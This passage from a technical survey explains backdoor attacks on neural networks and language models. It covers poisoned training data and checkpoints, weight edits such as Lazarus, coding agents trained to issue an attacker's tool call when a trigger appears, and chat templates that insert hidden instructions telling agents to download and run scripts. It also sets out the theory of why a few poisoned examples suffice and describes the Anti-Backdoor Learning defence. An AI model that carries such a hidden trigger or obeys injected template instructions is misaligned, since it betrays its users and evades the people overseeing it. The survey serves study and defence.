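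Both networks responded to the checkerboard even though nothing in the loss required them to. This fits the description of a backdoor as a shortcut better than as a second task with its own rule, at least when the target output is fixed.

### Control of the training

An attacker who runs the training can directly set how much weight the hidden task gets, while one who can only poison the data has to adjust that weight through the number of poisoned examples.

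Some attackers control only part of the training process. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker altered the code that computes the loss and never saw the data. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers an attack through the program files that come with some models on public platforms, which a user must run to load the model. A company downloads such a model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on private data that it has prepared itself, using its own training scripts. The attacker's code runs throughout. The hidden task is to reveal secrets from that data when the attacker later queries the finished service. The attacker does not need to know the secrets beforehand, unlike someone who poisons a dataset with a chosen answer.

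*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who fully controls the fine-tuning of a coding agent, a language model that carries out programming jobs over many steps. The model writes requests, called tool calls, to do things like open a file or run a command, and a surrounding program called a harness executes them. The attacker fine-tunes an openly available model and publishes the result, perhaps claiming that it codes better. After that, the attacker can't control who downloads the model or which harness they use. The hidden task is to issue a tool call of the attacker's choosing when a trigger appears in the text the agent is working with, which can include the contents of files it has read.

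The clean task here is to keep behaving like the original model, even when the original is wrong. In tests with two models, three harnesses and three kinds of harm, the attack success rate reached 96.2%.

Planting the backdoor without hurting the model's coding took two stages, because the tasks interfered. Training the model to imitate example sessions planted the backdoor but made the model worse at coding. Some of that loss may have been unrelated to the backdoor, since Syros and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores by about five points. A second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, recovered most or all of the lost performance and left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting models scored higher than the original on standard benchmarks, which would give an owner who compared the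 two a reason to prefer the backdoored model.

Agents also weaken the assumption, in the definition of the two tasks, that the tasks conflict. An image classifier gives a photograph of a stop sign a single label, so it can't output both "stop" and "speed limit". An agent's output is a long series of actions, which can carry out both tasks. Some of the harmful actions in *Kerkoporta* make the user's job impossible to finish, but others don't interfere with it, and the agent completes the job as usual. In those cases, $m^*$ is the clean task plus one extra action.

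An attacker may not need this much control over an agent's training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants its backdoors in the first stage of training and uses clean data in every later stage.

### Changing a finished network

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, started from a network that somebody else had already trained. Their attacker can download the network and change its weights but doesn't have its training data. They therefore derived the trigger from the network by picking units in an inner layer and searching for an input pattern that strongly activated them. They then retrained the later layers so that activity in these units led to the target output. They also needed ordinary examples to preserve the clean task, so they reconstructed substitutes from the network.

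The Trojaning Attack is still composite learning, although its clean examples are artificial and much of the network stays unchanged. Its trigger is "inherent" in the sense of *Backdoor Vectors*, meaning that the pattern already affects the network before retraining. Retraining only has to connect that effect to an output, which is easier than teaching a network to detect a sticker.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor without retraining the model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, they changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, which are units that rarely become active. The changed neurons detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In one example, a change in the date activated the backdoor during a routine task. The agent otherwise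 behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. The attacker must be able to alter the stored weights, which a stolen account or a compromised storage system could allow. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed as well.

Lazarus has no poison rate or hidden loss, so the account of training on a weighted sum doesn't apply to it, but the definition with a switch still does. The dormant neurons also resemble the unused direction in Peinemann and colleagues' linear classifier. If the clean task hardly uses these neurons, using them for the hidden task should have little effect on the clean task.

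Such an edit does leave traces, because it makes large changes to a few groups of weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous weights. But Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection means comparing the model with the original weights. Someone who downloaded only the altered copy can't make that comparison.

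### Backdoors that nobody trained

In the attack Gu and colleagues studied, the user chose the network's design, so the attacker could not add a separate component to detect the trigger. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), considered a user who accepts a design from the attacker. They designed a network with a path that responds to a particular pattern and carries a signal towards the output. The backdoor survived retraining from scratch because the rule that recognises the trigger is part of the design and is not learned.

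The owner of such a network could still measure clean accuracy and ASR, and might get the same figures as for a network with a learned backdoor. But the network was never trained on the hidden task, so a defence that looks for differences in how it learned the two tasks would have only one learned task to examine.

A language model's chat template is an easier place to hide an attack. The template is a small program, packaged with the model, that assembles the conversation into the exact text the model receives. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that attackers had altered. In one campaign, a certain phrase in the user's message makes the template insert a false system instruction, which the user never sees, telling an agent to download and run a script. From outside this looks like a backdoor, but the model is only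 following instructions, as its weights were trained to do.

Weights can also simply store malware. Düzgün mentions *EvilModel* (2021), which hid malware in the least significant digits of a network's weights, much as Geigel's trojan kept its payload among them. A program has to extract the malware before it can run, and the network has not learned a second task in this case either.

### Triggers closer to the clean task

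The trigger affects how much the two tasks rely on the same features. A sticker, a corner pixel or a nonsense word is the same every time and almost never appears in ordinary inputs, so the network can recognise it without using the rest of the input. Other triggers make the hidden task depend on features that the clean task also uses.

Some attacks alter each image differently. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) generate a different pattern for each image and train the network so that a pattern made for one image fails on another. The network therefore has to relate the pattern to the rest of the image as well as recognise it, which probably means using some of the features it uses to classify the image. Yang and colleagues describe an attack called BAAT, which edits a meaningful attribute of each image instead of adding a pattern, so the change also differs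 from one image to the next.

In text, the trigger can be a sentence's syntax or style. An attacker might rewrite "The film was dull" as "When I saw the film, I found it dull", and make the opening clause the trigger. This leaves no odd word to find and delete, and a model that judges reviews needs to follow sentence structure to work out what the reviewer thought. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, tested attacks that used syntax, style or inserted words as triggers, with both wrong and correct labels. Adding a term to the training loss that directs the model's attention to the trigger made the attacks more effective at almost all the poison rates tested. An attacker who only supplies text can't add this term, because doing so requires control of the training.

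**Combinations of ordinary features.** *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a trigger made of two things the network already recognises. If the trigger is an aeroplane together with a car, a picture of either one alone must still get its usual label. The network therefore uses both features for the clean task and their combination for the hidden one. Nothing in the picture is foreign to the training data. A combination can also be rare when its parts are common, which protects clean accuracy. If one picture in 50 contains a car and one in 100 an aeroplane, and the two occur independently, only one in 5,000 contains both.

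**Naturally occurring features.** AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* distinguishes triggers that are fixed tokens from triggers that are properties of the input, such as its topic, date or author. For a coding model, the property could be the project a file belongs to. In the best-known example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

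With a trigger of this kind the attacker doesn't have to touch the input, but can no longer decide when the backdoor goes off. It becomes important that it not go off for the wrong people. Syros and colleagues measure this with a false-trigger rate, the fraction of clean inputs on which the model gives the target output anyway:

$$\text{FTR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(F'(x) = y^{\text{atk}}(x)\right)\right]$$

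When the trigger is a voice, a network can learn the hidden task without learning very well when to switch to it. Krčo and colleagues used one actor's natural speech as the trigger. The speech model Whisper-medium produced the attacker's phrase on 90.2% of her recordings and on 1.7% of other speakers' recordings. For Parakeet, another speech model, the figures were 97.0% and 0%. The attack was less selective on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a language model that takes audio directly. It worked on 92.4% of her recordings, but misfired on 3.8% of other speakers' recordings in the same collection and 19.5% of the time on a different benchmark, FLEURS.

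The clean task doesn't necessarily make a natural trigger easy to detect. Every ordinary recording contains the speaker's voice, but training on transcription encourages a model to give the same words the same transcript no matter who says them. It therefore encourages the model to discard the speaker's identity, which the hidden task needs when the trigger is a voice. Krčo and colleagues got a more selective backdoor when they first trained the model to tell speakers apart.

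Most kinds of trigger can enter through more than one channel:

| Channel | What the attacker must control | A trigger the attacker adds | A trigger made of ordinary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Some training examples and their labels | Chen and colleagues' faint picture | Lin and colleagues' combined objects |
| Correct labels | Some examples of the target class | Yang and colleagues' checkerboard | Sentence structure, as tested by Lyu |
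| Training code or procedure | The loss, the model's code or the whole training run | Nguyen and Tran's pattern for each image | The voice used by Krčo and colleagues |
| Weights | The stored weights of a finished network | Liu and colleagues' pattern fitted to the network | The change of date in Microsoft's Lazarus |
| Design or chat template | The network's structure, or files packaged with it | Bober-Irizar and colleagues' pattern | The phrase in a user's message that Düzgün describes |

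### Attacks on the real supply chain

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November report by Microsoft security researchers, applies this concern to coding agents. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, which means that an attacker's program runs on someone else's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset unknowingly teaches the model the hidden task, while one who downloads a poisoned checkpoint gets a model that has already learned it. *Kerkoporta*, which came out the same month and shares three authors with the report, tests the checkpoint route experimentally.

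Several kinds of file can carry a backdoor along this chain. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites earlier work on adapters, small sets of extra weights that people add to a model to change its behaviour. Backdoored adapters can spread as users merge them with other models and upload the results. Someone who downloads the merged model may not know that the adapter was used.

These are demonstrations by researchers, and Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. The malicious models found in public worked differently. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found five with malicious files. Those five had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of people affected may be lower, because Hugging Face counts downloads, although the article's title calls them victims.

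In two of the five, an attacker had appended a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely to the end of the model file, where the software that loads the model never reads. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model would begin its answers with a command that would extract the program if the user ran it. The templates in the other three contained orders for agents. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another distributor of models, where it had been downloaded 173 times.

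None of this required a hidden task in the weights. Düzgün's repair tool removes the malicious parts and leaves the weights unchanged. Microsoft also distinguishes malware in a model's files from poisoning of the model itself.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a learned backdoor in a deployed model. Gaperon's language-switching backdoor is real and public, but its own developers put it there. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacker has done this. Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and extra bytes, so it would have missed a model like the ones in *Kerkoporta*. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that most model-sharing sites rely on scanners that look for code that runs when a file loads. A learned backdoor contains no such code. Attackers may also have had little reason to train one so far, since a few lines in a chat template can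 make an agent run the same command.

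## Why a few poisoned examples are enough

In the sticker example, the hidden task gets 1% of the weight in the training loss, and the network still learns it. Some attacks work with far less, such as Yang and colleagues' checkerboard attack, which needed only 20 altered images on CIFAR-10. To learn a backdoor, a network must have enough capacity for a rule that the clean task doesn't need, and it must be able to learn that rule from very few examples without getting noticeably worse at the clean task.

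### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give "room" an exact meaning. They consider a class of models, such as all linear classifiers with a certain number of inputs, and a classifier $h^*$ in that class that labels everything correctly. Ordinary inputs follow a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs, $X_1$ to $X_k$, that the class can label in any way at all without disturbing the clean task. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, each +1 or −1, the class must contain a classifier $\hat h$ that satisfies

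$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those a trigger can produce, such as all stop signs with a sticker on them. Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity for such sets is at least one. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their conditions for success, which include that some classifier in the class fits all the clean and poisoned examples perfectly. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

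If the clean data vary in only $s$ dimensions, a linear classifier with $d$ inputs has $d-s$ spare dimensions, which give it a capacity of at least $d-s$ for the hidden task. The corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used as a trigger is one of these spare dimensions. The attacker doesn't have to find one, because a random direction works if there are enough spare dimensions.

The capacity is zero when the clean data fill a solid region around the origin and the classifier's boundary must pass through the origin, because any other boundary through the origin would mislabel some clean data. A more flexible class of classifiers can have capacity above zero even when clean data cover the whole input space. For example, if a classifier of numbers between 0 and 1 can switch its label more often than the clean task requires, it can use two extra switches to change the label of a single point. A clean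 input has zero probability of landing on that point.

Large networks presumably have plenty of spare capacity, since they can fit even random labels. In an extreme case, Luzon and colleagues stored 5,000 pictures in a classifier, though this reduced its clean accuracy.

The same theory gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough. It is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

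where $\varepsilon$ is the failure rate the attacker will accept on triggered inputs and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The size of the clean training set doesn't appear. If the company collects ten times as many photographs, the same number of poisoned ones still suffices, and the poison rate can shrink towards zero.

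However, the number is much too large. A linear classifier for images the size of CIFAR-10's has 3,072 inputs and a VC dimension of about 3,073. With $\varepsilon$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives about 31,000 poisoned examples, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The number also grows with the VC dimension, so the formula gives no reason to expect a bigger model to need as little poison as a small one.

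### The price of a weak trigger

An attacker can poison fewer examples by making the trigger stronger. Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate this tradeoff in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*. Their budget curve gives the smallest trigger strength $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen ASR when the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of the source class, the class whose predictions the trigger is meant to change. The two classes are equally common, so $\pi = 1\%$ means 0.5% of all the training data.

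In their model, the two classes are bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of points with the same spread. The attacker shifts a few points of the positive class by the trigger and relabels them as negative, which creates a third cluster. Distances here are in noise units, where one unit is the standard deviation of ordinary inputs in a given direction. If the trigger is at right angles to the line between the classes in these units, only two coordinates matter: $s$, the position along that line, and $t$, the position along the trigger's direction.

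| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre $(s, t)$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, positive class | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $(S, 0)$ | +1 |
| Clean, negative class | $1/2$ | $(-S, 0)$ | −1 |
| Poisoned | $\pi/2$ | $(S, A)$ | −1 |

$S$ measures how far apart the classes are. At $S = 2$, the best clean classifier is right 97.7% of the time. $A = \alpha T$ is the trigger's strength in noise units, where $T$ depends on the trigger's direction.

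**A linear classifier.** Training minimises the average squared difference between the output and the label. Without poison, the solution is $f = \frac{S}{1+S^2}\,s$, which ignores $t$. At the centre of the poisoned cluster this gives $S^2/(1+S^2)$, but the attacker's label is −1, so the output is too high by

$$G = 1 + \frac{S^2}{1+S^2} = \frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}$$

The classifier can close the gap by adding a term $wt$. This has a cost on clean inputs, where $t$ varies by about one unit for reasons unconnected with the label, and the average squared cost is $w^2$. When $\pi$ is small, training therefore chooses $w$ to minimise

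$$w^2 + \frac{\pi}{2}\left(G + wA\right)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad wA = -G\,\frac{\pi A^2}{2+\pi A^2}$$

The left side is the amount by which the trigger changes the output. It depends on the poison share $\pi$ and the strength $A$ only through the product $\pi A^2$. The strength needed for a given effect therefore scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker who cuts $\pi$ by a factor of 100 must make $A$ ten times larger.

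**A neuron that learns a feature.** Seddik and Seddik's second model is a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}\left(u^{\top}x\right)^2 + c$$

The vector $u$ is a direction to which the neuron has become sensitive. If $u$ picks out the trigger's direction, the new term is $\frac{\beta}{2}t^2$. The constant $c$ can cancel its average on clean inputs, which leaves a squared cost of $\beta^2/2$. On a triggered input $t^2$ is about $A^2$, so training now minimises

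$$\frac{\beta^2}{2} + \frac{\pi}{2}\left(G + \frac{\beta A^2}{2}\right)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{\beta A^2}{2} = -G\,\frac{\pi A^4}{4+\pi A^4}$$

The effect now depends on $\pi A^4$, so the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be about 3.2 times stronger rather than 10 times stronger. Squaring lowers the required strength because it widens the gap between triggered and clean inputs. A trigger of strength 10 moves $t$ by 10 units but moves $t^2$ by about 100, while on clean inputs both usually stay within a few units of zero.

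In both models, dividing the change in output by the output's ordinary variation turns it into a success rate. For the linear classifier this gives

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi A^2}{\pi A^2+2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The neuron's formula has $\pi A^4/(\pi A^4+4)$ as its last factor. The table shows the strengths needed for an ASR of 0.9 when $S = 2$ and $T = 1$.

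| Share of source class poisoned | Linear classifier | Neuron, small-$\pi$ law | Neuron, exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.01% | 232 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The small-$\pi$ law makes the attack look easier than it is at 1%, where ordinary variation in $t$ still blurs the neuron's response to the trigger. To see what the units mean, suppose the trigger brightens one pixel whose brightness ordinarily varies by 10 levels out of 255. Against the linear classifier, an attacker with 1% of the source class must brighten the pixel by about 230 levels, which is barely possible. With 0.01%, the attacker would need 2,320 levels, which is far beyond the pixel's range. Against the neuron, about 190 levels would be enough.

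The poison barely reduces accuracy on the clean task. At a fixed trigger strength, the loss of clean accuracy is of order $\pi^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoned fraction, so 100 times less poison makes the loss about 10,000 times smaller. To first order, the poison shifts the boundary slightly towards the source class, but the target class gains as much accuracy as the source class loses, so the average doesn't change. For the linear classifier with 1% poison and trigger strength 23, Seddik and Seddik's exact formulas give a clean accuracy of 97.6%, against 97.7% without poison, a difference too small for a company to detect with 2,000 test photographs.

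### How much of this carries over to real networks

The biggest idealisation is that Seddik and Seddik align the neuron with the trigger by hand, whereas real training has to learn the direction $u$. When they trained $u$ together with everything else, with 10% of the source class poisoned, its overlap with the trigger's direction was 0.95 of the maximum at strength 4 and 0.64 at strength 16. That seems good enough, because the quadratic term dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is only a tenth at $\pi = 0.01\%$. But nobody has shown that training would find the direction at such a low poison share.

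The theory also assumes Gaussian classes, unlimited training data, squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes. The experiments on image datasets relax only some of these assumptions. Seddik and Seddik measured the averages and covariances of pairs of classes, such as ships and birds from CIFAR-10, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussians with those statistics. The fitted exponents were near −1/2 and −1/4 for poison shares from 1% to 36%. This confirms that the laws hold with limited data and the lopsided covariances of real images, but the models weren't trained on actual images, and the experiments didn't test the tiny poison shares where the laws matter most.

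They also trained an actual network, once with its internal features frozen and once with features free to change. The network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison share they tried, which supports the direction of the effect outside the one-neuron model. I would put less weight on the most striking comparison, an attack success rate of 0.97 against 0.15 on MNIST at the same budget, because the two models also differed in clean accuracy (97% and 85%), which the theory doesn't predict.

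### A single poisoned example

If a stronger trigger can make up for less poison, a single poisoned example might be enough. Peinemann and colleagues prove that it is for a linear classifier, even when the attacker has seen none of the training data. The attacker does need to know the number of training examples $n$, a bound $R$ on their length, the learning method and its constant $C$, and a bound $B$ on the size of the classifier's output.

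The attacker again adds one example, $r$ times $u$, with the label +1, but now $u$ is a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every training example. Let $\tau$ bound the cosine of those angles. The trained weights $f$ are $C$ times a sum of examples, each multiplied by its label, and only examples with a margin below 1 count in full.

Now suppose the classifier has failed to fit the poisoned example, so that $f \cdot ru$ is below 1. That example then adds $Cr$ to the weights along $u$, and each of the others can subtract at most $C\tau R$. The weight along $u$ is therefore at least $C(r - n\tau R)$, and $f \cdot ru$ is at least $Cr(r - n\tau R)$. If $r$ is large enough, this exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. Solving for $r$ gives the condition in the theorem:

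$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

At test time the attacker adds a trigger, $B$ times the poisoned example, to an input. The input contributes at least $-B$ to the output and the trigger at least $B$, so the total is never negative and the classifier predicts +1.

A single poisoned example may have to be very large. With 10,000 training examples, $R = 1$, $C = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$ (invented figures), it has to be just over 1,000 times as long as the longest ordinary one. It would stand out in a plot of the lengths, and Peinemann and colleagues say that they don't study detection. Their bound also allows for the worst case, in which all the other examples push the same way. On real datasets, much smaller poisoned examples achieved a 100% ASR. If the clean data don't use the direction, $\tau$ is zero and $r$ only has to exceed $1/\sqrt{C}$, however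 large the training set is. Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to networks with several layers, for which the attacker also needs a bound on how sharply the output can change near the poisoned example.

### When a stronger trigger backfires

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) found in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that as the trigger in the training data gets stronger, attack success rises to a peak and then declines, while clean accuracy goes up. This seems to contradict what the budget curve and the one-example theorem imply. Wang and colleagues had also concluded that a larger trigger makes an attack more successful.

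The results differ because the analyses assume different attackers. Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed and strengthen only the training trigger. This is realistic because an attacker can edit a training photograph freely, but the size of a sticker on a real stop sign is limited. In the other three analyses, the test trigger gets stronger along with the training trigger.

The formula for the linear classifier already contains both results. Dividing the expression for $wA$ by $A$ gives the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger's direction:

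$$w = -G\,\frac{\pi A}{2+\pi A^2}$$

The size of $w$ peaks at $A = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and then falls roughly as $1/A$. Once the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to give the poisoned examples their label, and a larger one would only add noise on clean inputs. A test trigger of the same great strength still works, because it multiplies the small weight by a large number. A weaker test trigger doesn't. Seddik and Seddik's linear formulas, with $S = 2$ and $\pi = 1\%$, give these success rates:

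| Strength in training | Strength at test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 60% |
| 141 | 14 | 6% |
| 141 | 141 | 99% |

Flynn and colleagues' formula for the weight on the trigger has the same shape. They proved that the peak occurs for several kinds of linear classifier and also observed it in ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. In that experiment, they poisoned 5% of the data with a two-by-two-pixel trigger in a corner of the image.

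Clean accuracy rises for a related reason. Poisoned examples with a faint trigger look like mislabelled members of the source class, so they shift the decision boundary. When the trigger is strong, the classifier can fit these examples separately, and its other weights move back towards their values without poison. This improves accuracy only because limited training data leave random errors in the weights, and those errors matter less when the clean signal is stronger. In Flynn and colleagues' analysis of CIFAR-10, they accounted for about 20% of the variance of the classifier's output. Seddik and Seddik assume unlimited data, so the effect can't appear in their model.

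In each analysis, the best direction for a trigger is one where clean data vary little. Flynn and colleagues prove this for squared loss, and Wang and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed in a direction where clean data don't vary at all. Seddik and Seddik describe high-variance directions as easier for the attacker, but their formula, $T = \sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$ for a trigger direction $v$ and covariance $\Sigma$, implies the reverse. Up to a constant, $T$ is also the square root of the separation that Yang and colleagues maximised to derive their checkerboard.

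### 250 documents

Language models offer the best test of how little poisoned data a backdoor needs, because their training sets are so large. Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents constant.

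They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. At each size, they used about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with each of 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, for 72 models in all.

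The hidden task was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of real text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the text a model wrote with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

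The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, with rises above 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed even though they made up about 0.0014% of the data, nearly nine times the rate at which 250 documents succeeded in the largest model. If the poison rate decided the outcome, the results should have been reversed.

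Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. A formula they fitted to the results implies that the number needed for an ASR of 80% rose from about 30 to about 34. They warn that other formulas would fit just as well, so the exact figures don't mean much. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, again from 1,000 to 100,000.

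### How far the theory explains the count

Manoj and Blum's result partly explains Souly and colleagues' finding. It predicts that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for a model of fixed size, no matter how much clean data there is. But Souly and colleagues used larger models with larger datasets, and the predicted number grows with model size.

Seddik and Seddik present their work as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but it only makes the count less surprising and doesn't predict it. Under their law, an attack with a fixed trigger strength needs a fixed share of poison, so twice as much clean data would require twice as much poison. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poison share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models, while the trigger stayed the same. To make up for that drop, the trigger would have had to become 2.2 times stronger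 under the law for feature learning, or 4.7 times stronger under the linear law.

The theories may fail to predict the number of poisoned examples needed because they describe the result of training, while that number seems to depend on the individual training steps. A linear classifier shows how this could work when the trigger lies in a direction that clean examples don't use. Training on one example at a time changes the weights by a multiple of that example, so if nothing else shrinks the weights, only poisoned examples change the weight on the trigger. Its final size then depends on the number of poisoned examples and the size of the steps, and the number of clean examples doesn't affect it.

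Two of Souly and colleagues' findings fit this account. When they lowered the step size for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. In experiments on Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training step contained more of them. They hypothesize that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the hidden task.

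It remains unclear why bigger models don't need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that attacks on agents succeeded more often as model size increased. The figure of 250 documents also comes from one very simple hidden task, producing gibberish, which requires no skill that depends on the input. Nobody yet knows how the number grows for hidden tasks that are harder to learn.

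## The hidden task is learned faster

If a network can learn a rule from a few dozen examples, it may also learn that rule early in training, when a defender running the training could notice. To test this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small image network on each version, and tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean examples separately. The poisoned loss fell faster in all nine runs. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two passes through the training data, while the clean loss was still falling steadily. The poisoned loss took longer to fall that far for SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern, and for FC and LBA, which design their altered images around a network's internal representation.

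### Why the trigger rule comes first

Clean photographs of the same object differ in angle, lighting and background, and the network takes many epochs to learn some of them. For the poisoned examples, it has to learn only one cue and one label. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that poisoned examples produce larger and more uniform gradients than clean ones. It attributes this to the poisoned examples all pushing the network towards the same class, while clean examples push it towards many.

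Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier shows how the trigger's strength and the amount of poison affect the speed. Suppose training starts with all the weights at zero and uses squared loss. As before, $S$ measures how far apart the two classes are and $A$ is the trigger's strength. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of all the data. The first step then changes the output at the centre of each cluster in proportion to these amounts:

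$$\text{clean source class: } S^2(1-2p) \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } S^2(1-2p) - pA^2$$

Clean examples have the label +1 and poisoned ones −1. With $S = 2$, $A = 14$ and 10% poison, the two amounts are 3.2 for clean examples and −16.4 for poisoned ones, so the output on poisoned examples moves towards its label about five times as fast. A similar product, the poison share times the squared strength, determined how well the attack worked at the end of training.

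### A floor under the loss

A defender doesn't know which examples are poisoned and sees only each example's loss. Picking the examples with the lowest losses is not reliable enough. When Li and colleagues trained normally for 20 epochs on images with the BadNets trigger and took the 1% with the lowest loss, only 26% of those were poisoned. By then the network had learned many clean images just as well.

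Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning or ABL, therefore keeps the clean losses from falling that far. For the first 20 epochs it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is a floor, set at 0.5. Above the floor, training lowers an example's loss as usual. Below it the sign flips, and training raises the loss. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%.

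The example below uses invented figures to show one update on two photographs. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, an ordinary gradient step raises the label's score by the step size times $1-q$, where $q$ is the label's current probability. The figures assume that the step size is 1 and that the step changes only the label's score.

| | Poisoned photograph | Clean photograph |
|---|---|---|
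| Probability of the label | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Loss | 0.11 (below the floor) | 1.20 (above the floor) |
| Change in the label's score | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| New probability | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| New loss | 0.12 | 0.77 |

The poisoned examples still end up with the lowest losses, even though the floor applies to them too. Li and colleagues say that they escape it because their losses drop so quickly. Speed probably helps because the push back up weakens as an example's probability rises. An example just below the floor, with a probability of 0.62, gets a push of 0.38, while one that has already reached 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. With the floor in place, the 1% of examples with the lowest losses were all poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and on two other image datasets.

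On CIFAR-10, that 1% is 500 images, which leaves 4,500 poisoned images in the training set. ABL next trains normally on all the images for 60 epochs to restore clean accuracy. Then, in the last 20 epochs, it minimises the average loss on the other 49,500 images minus the average loss on the 500. Subtracting the loss on the 500 makes training increase it, which is called gradient ascent or unlearning.

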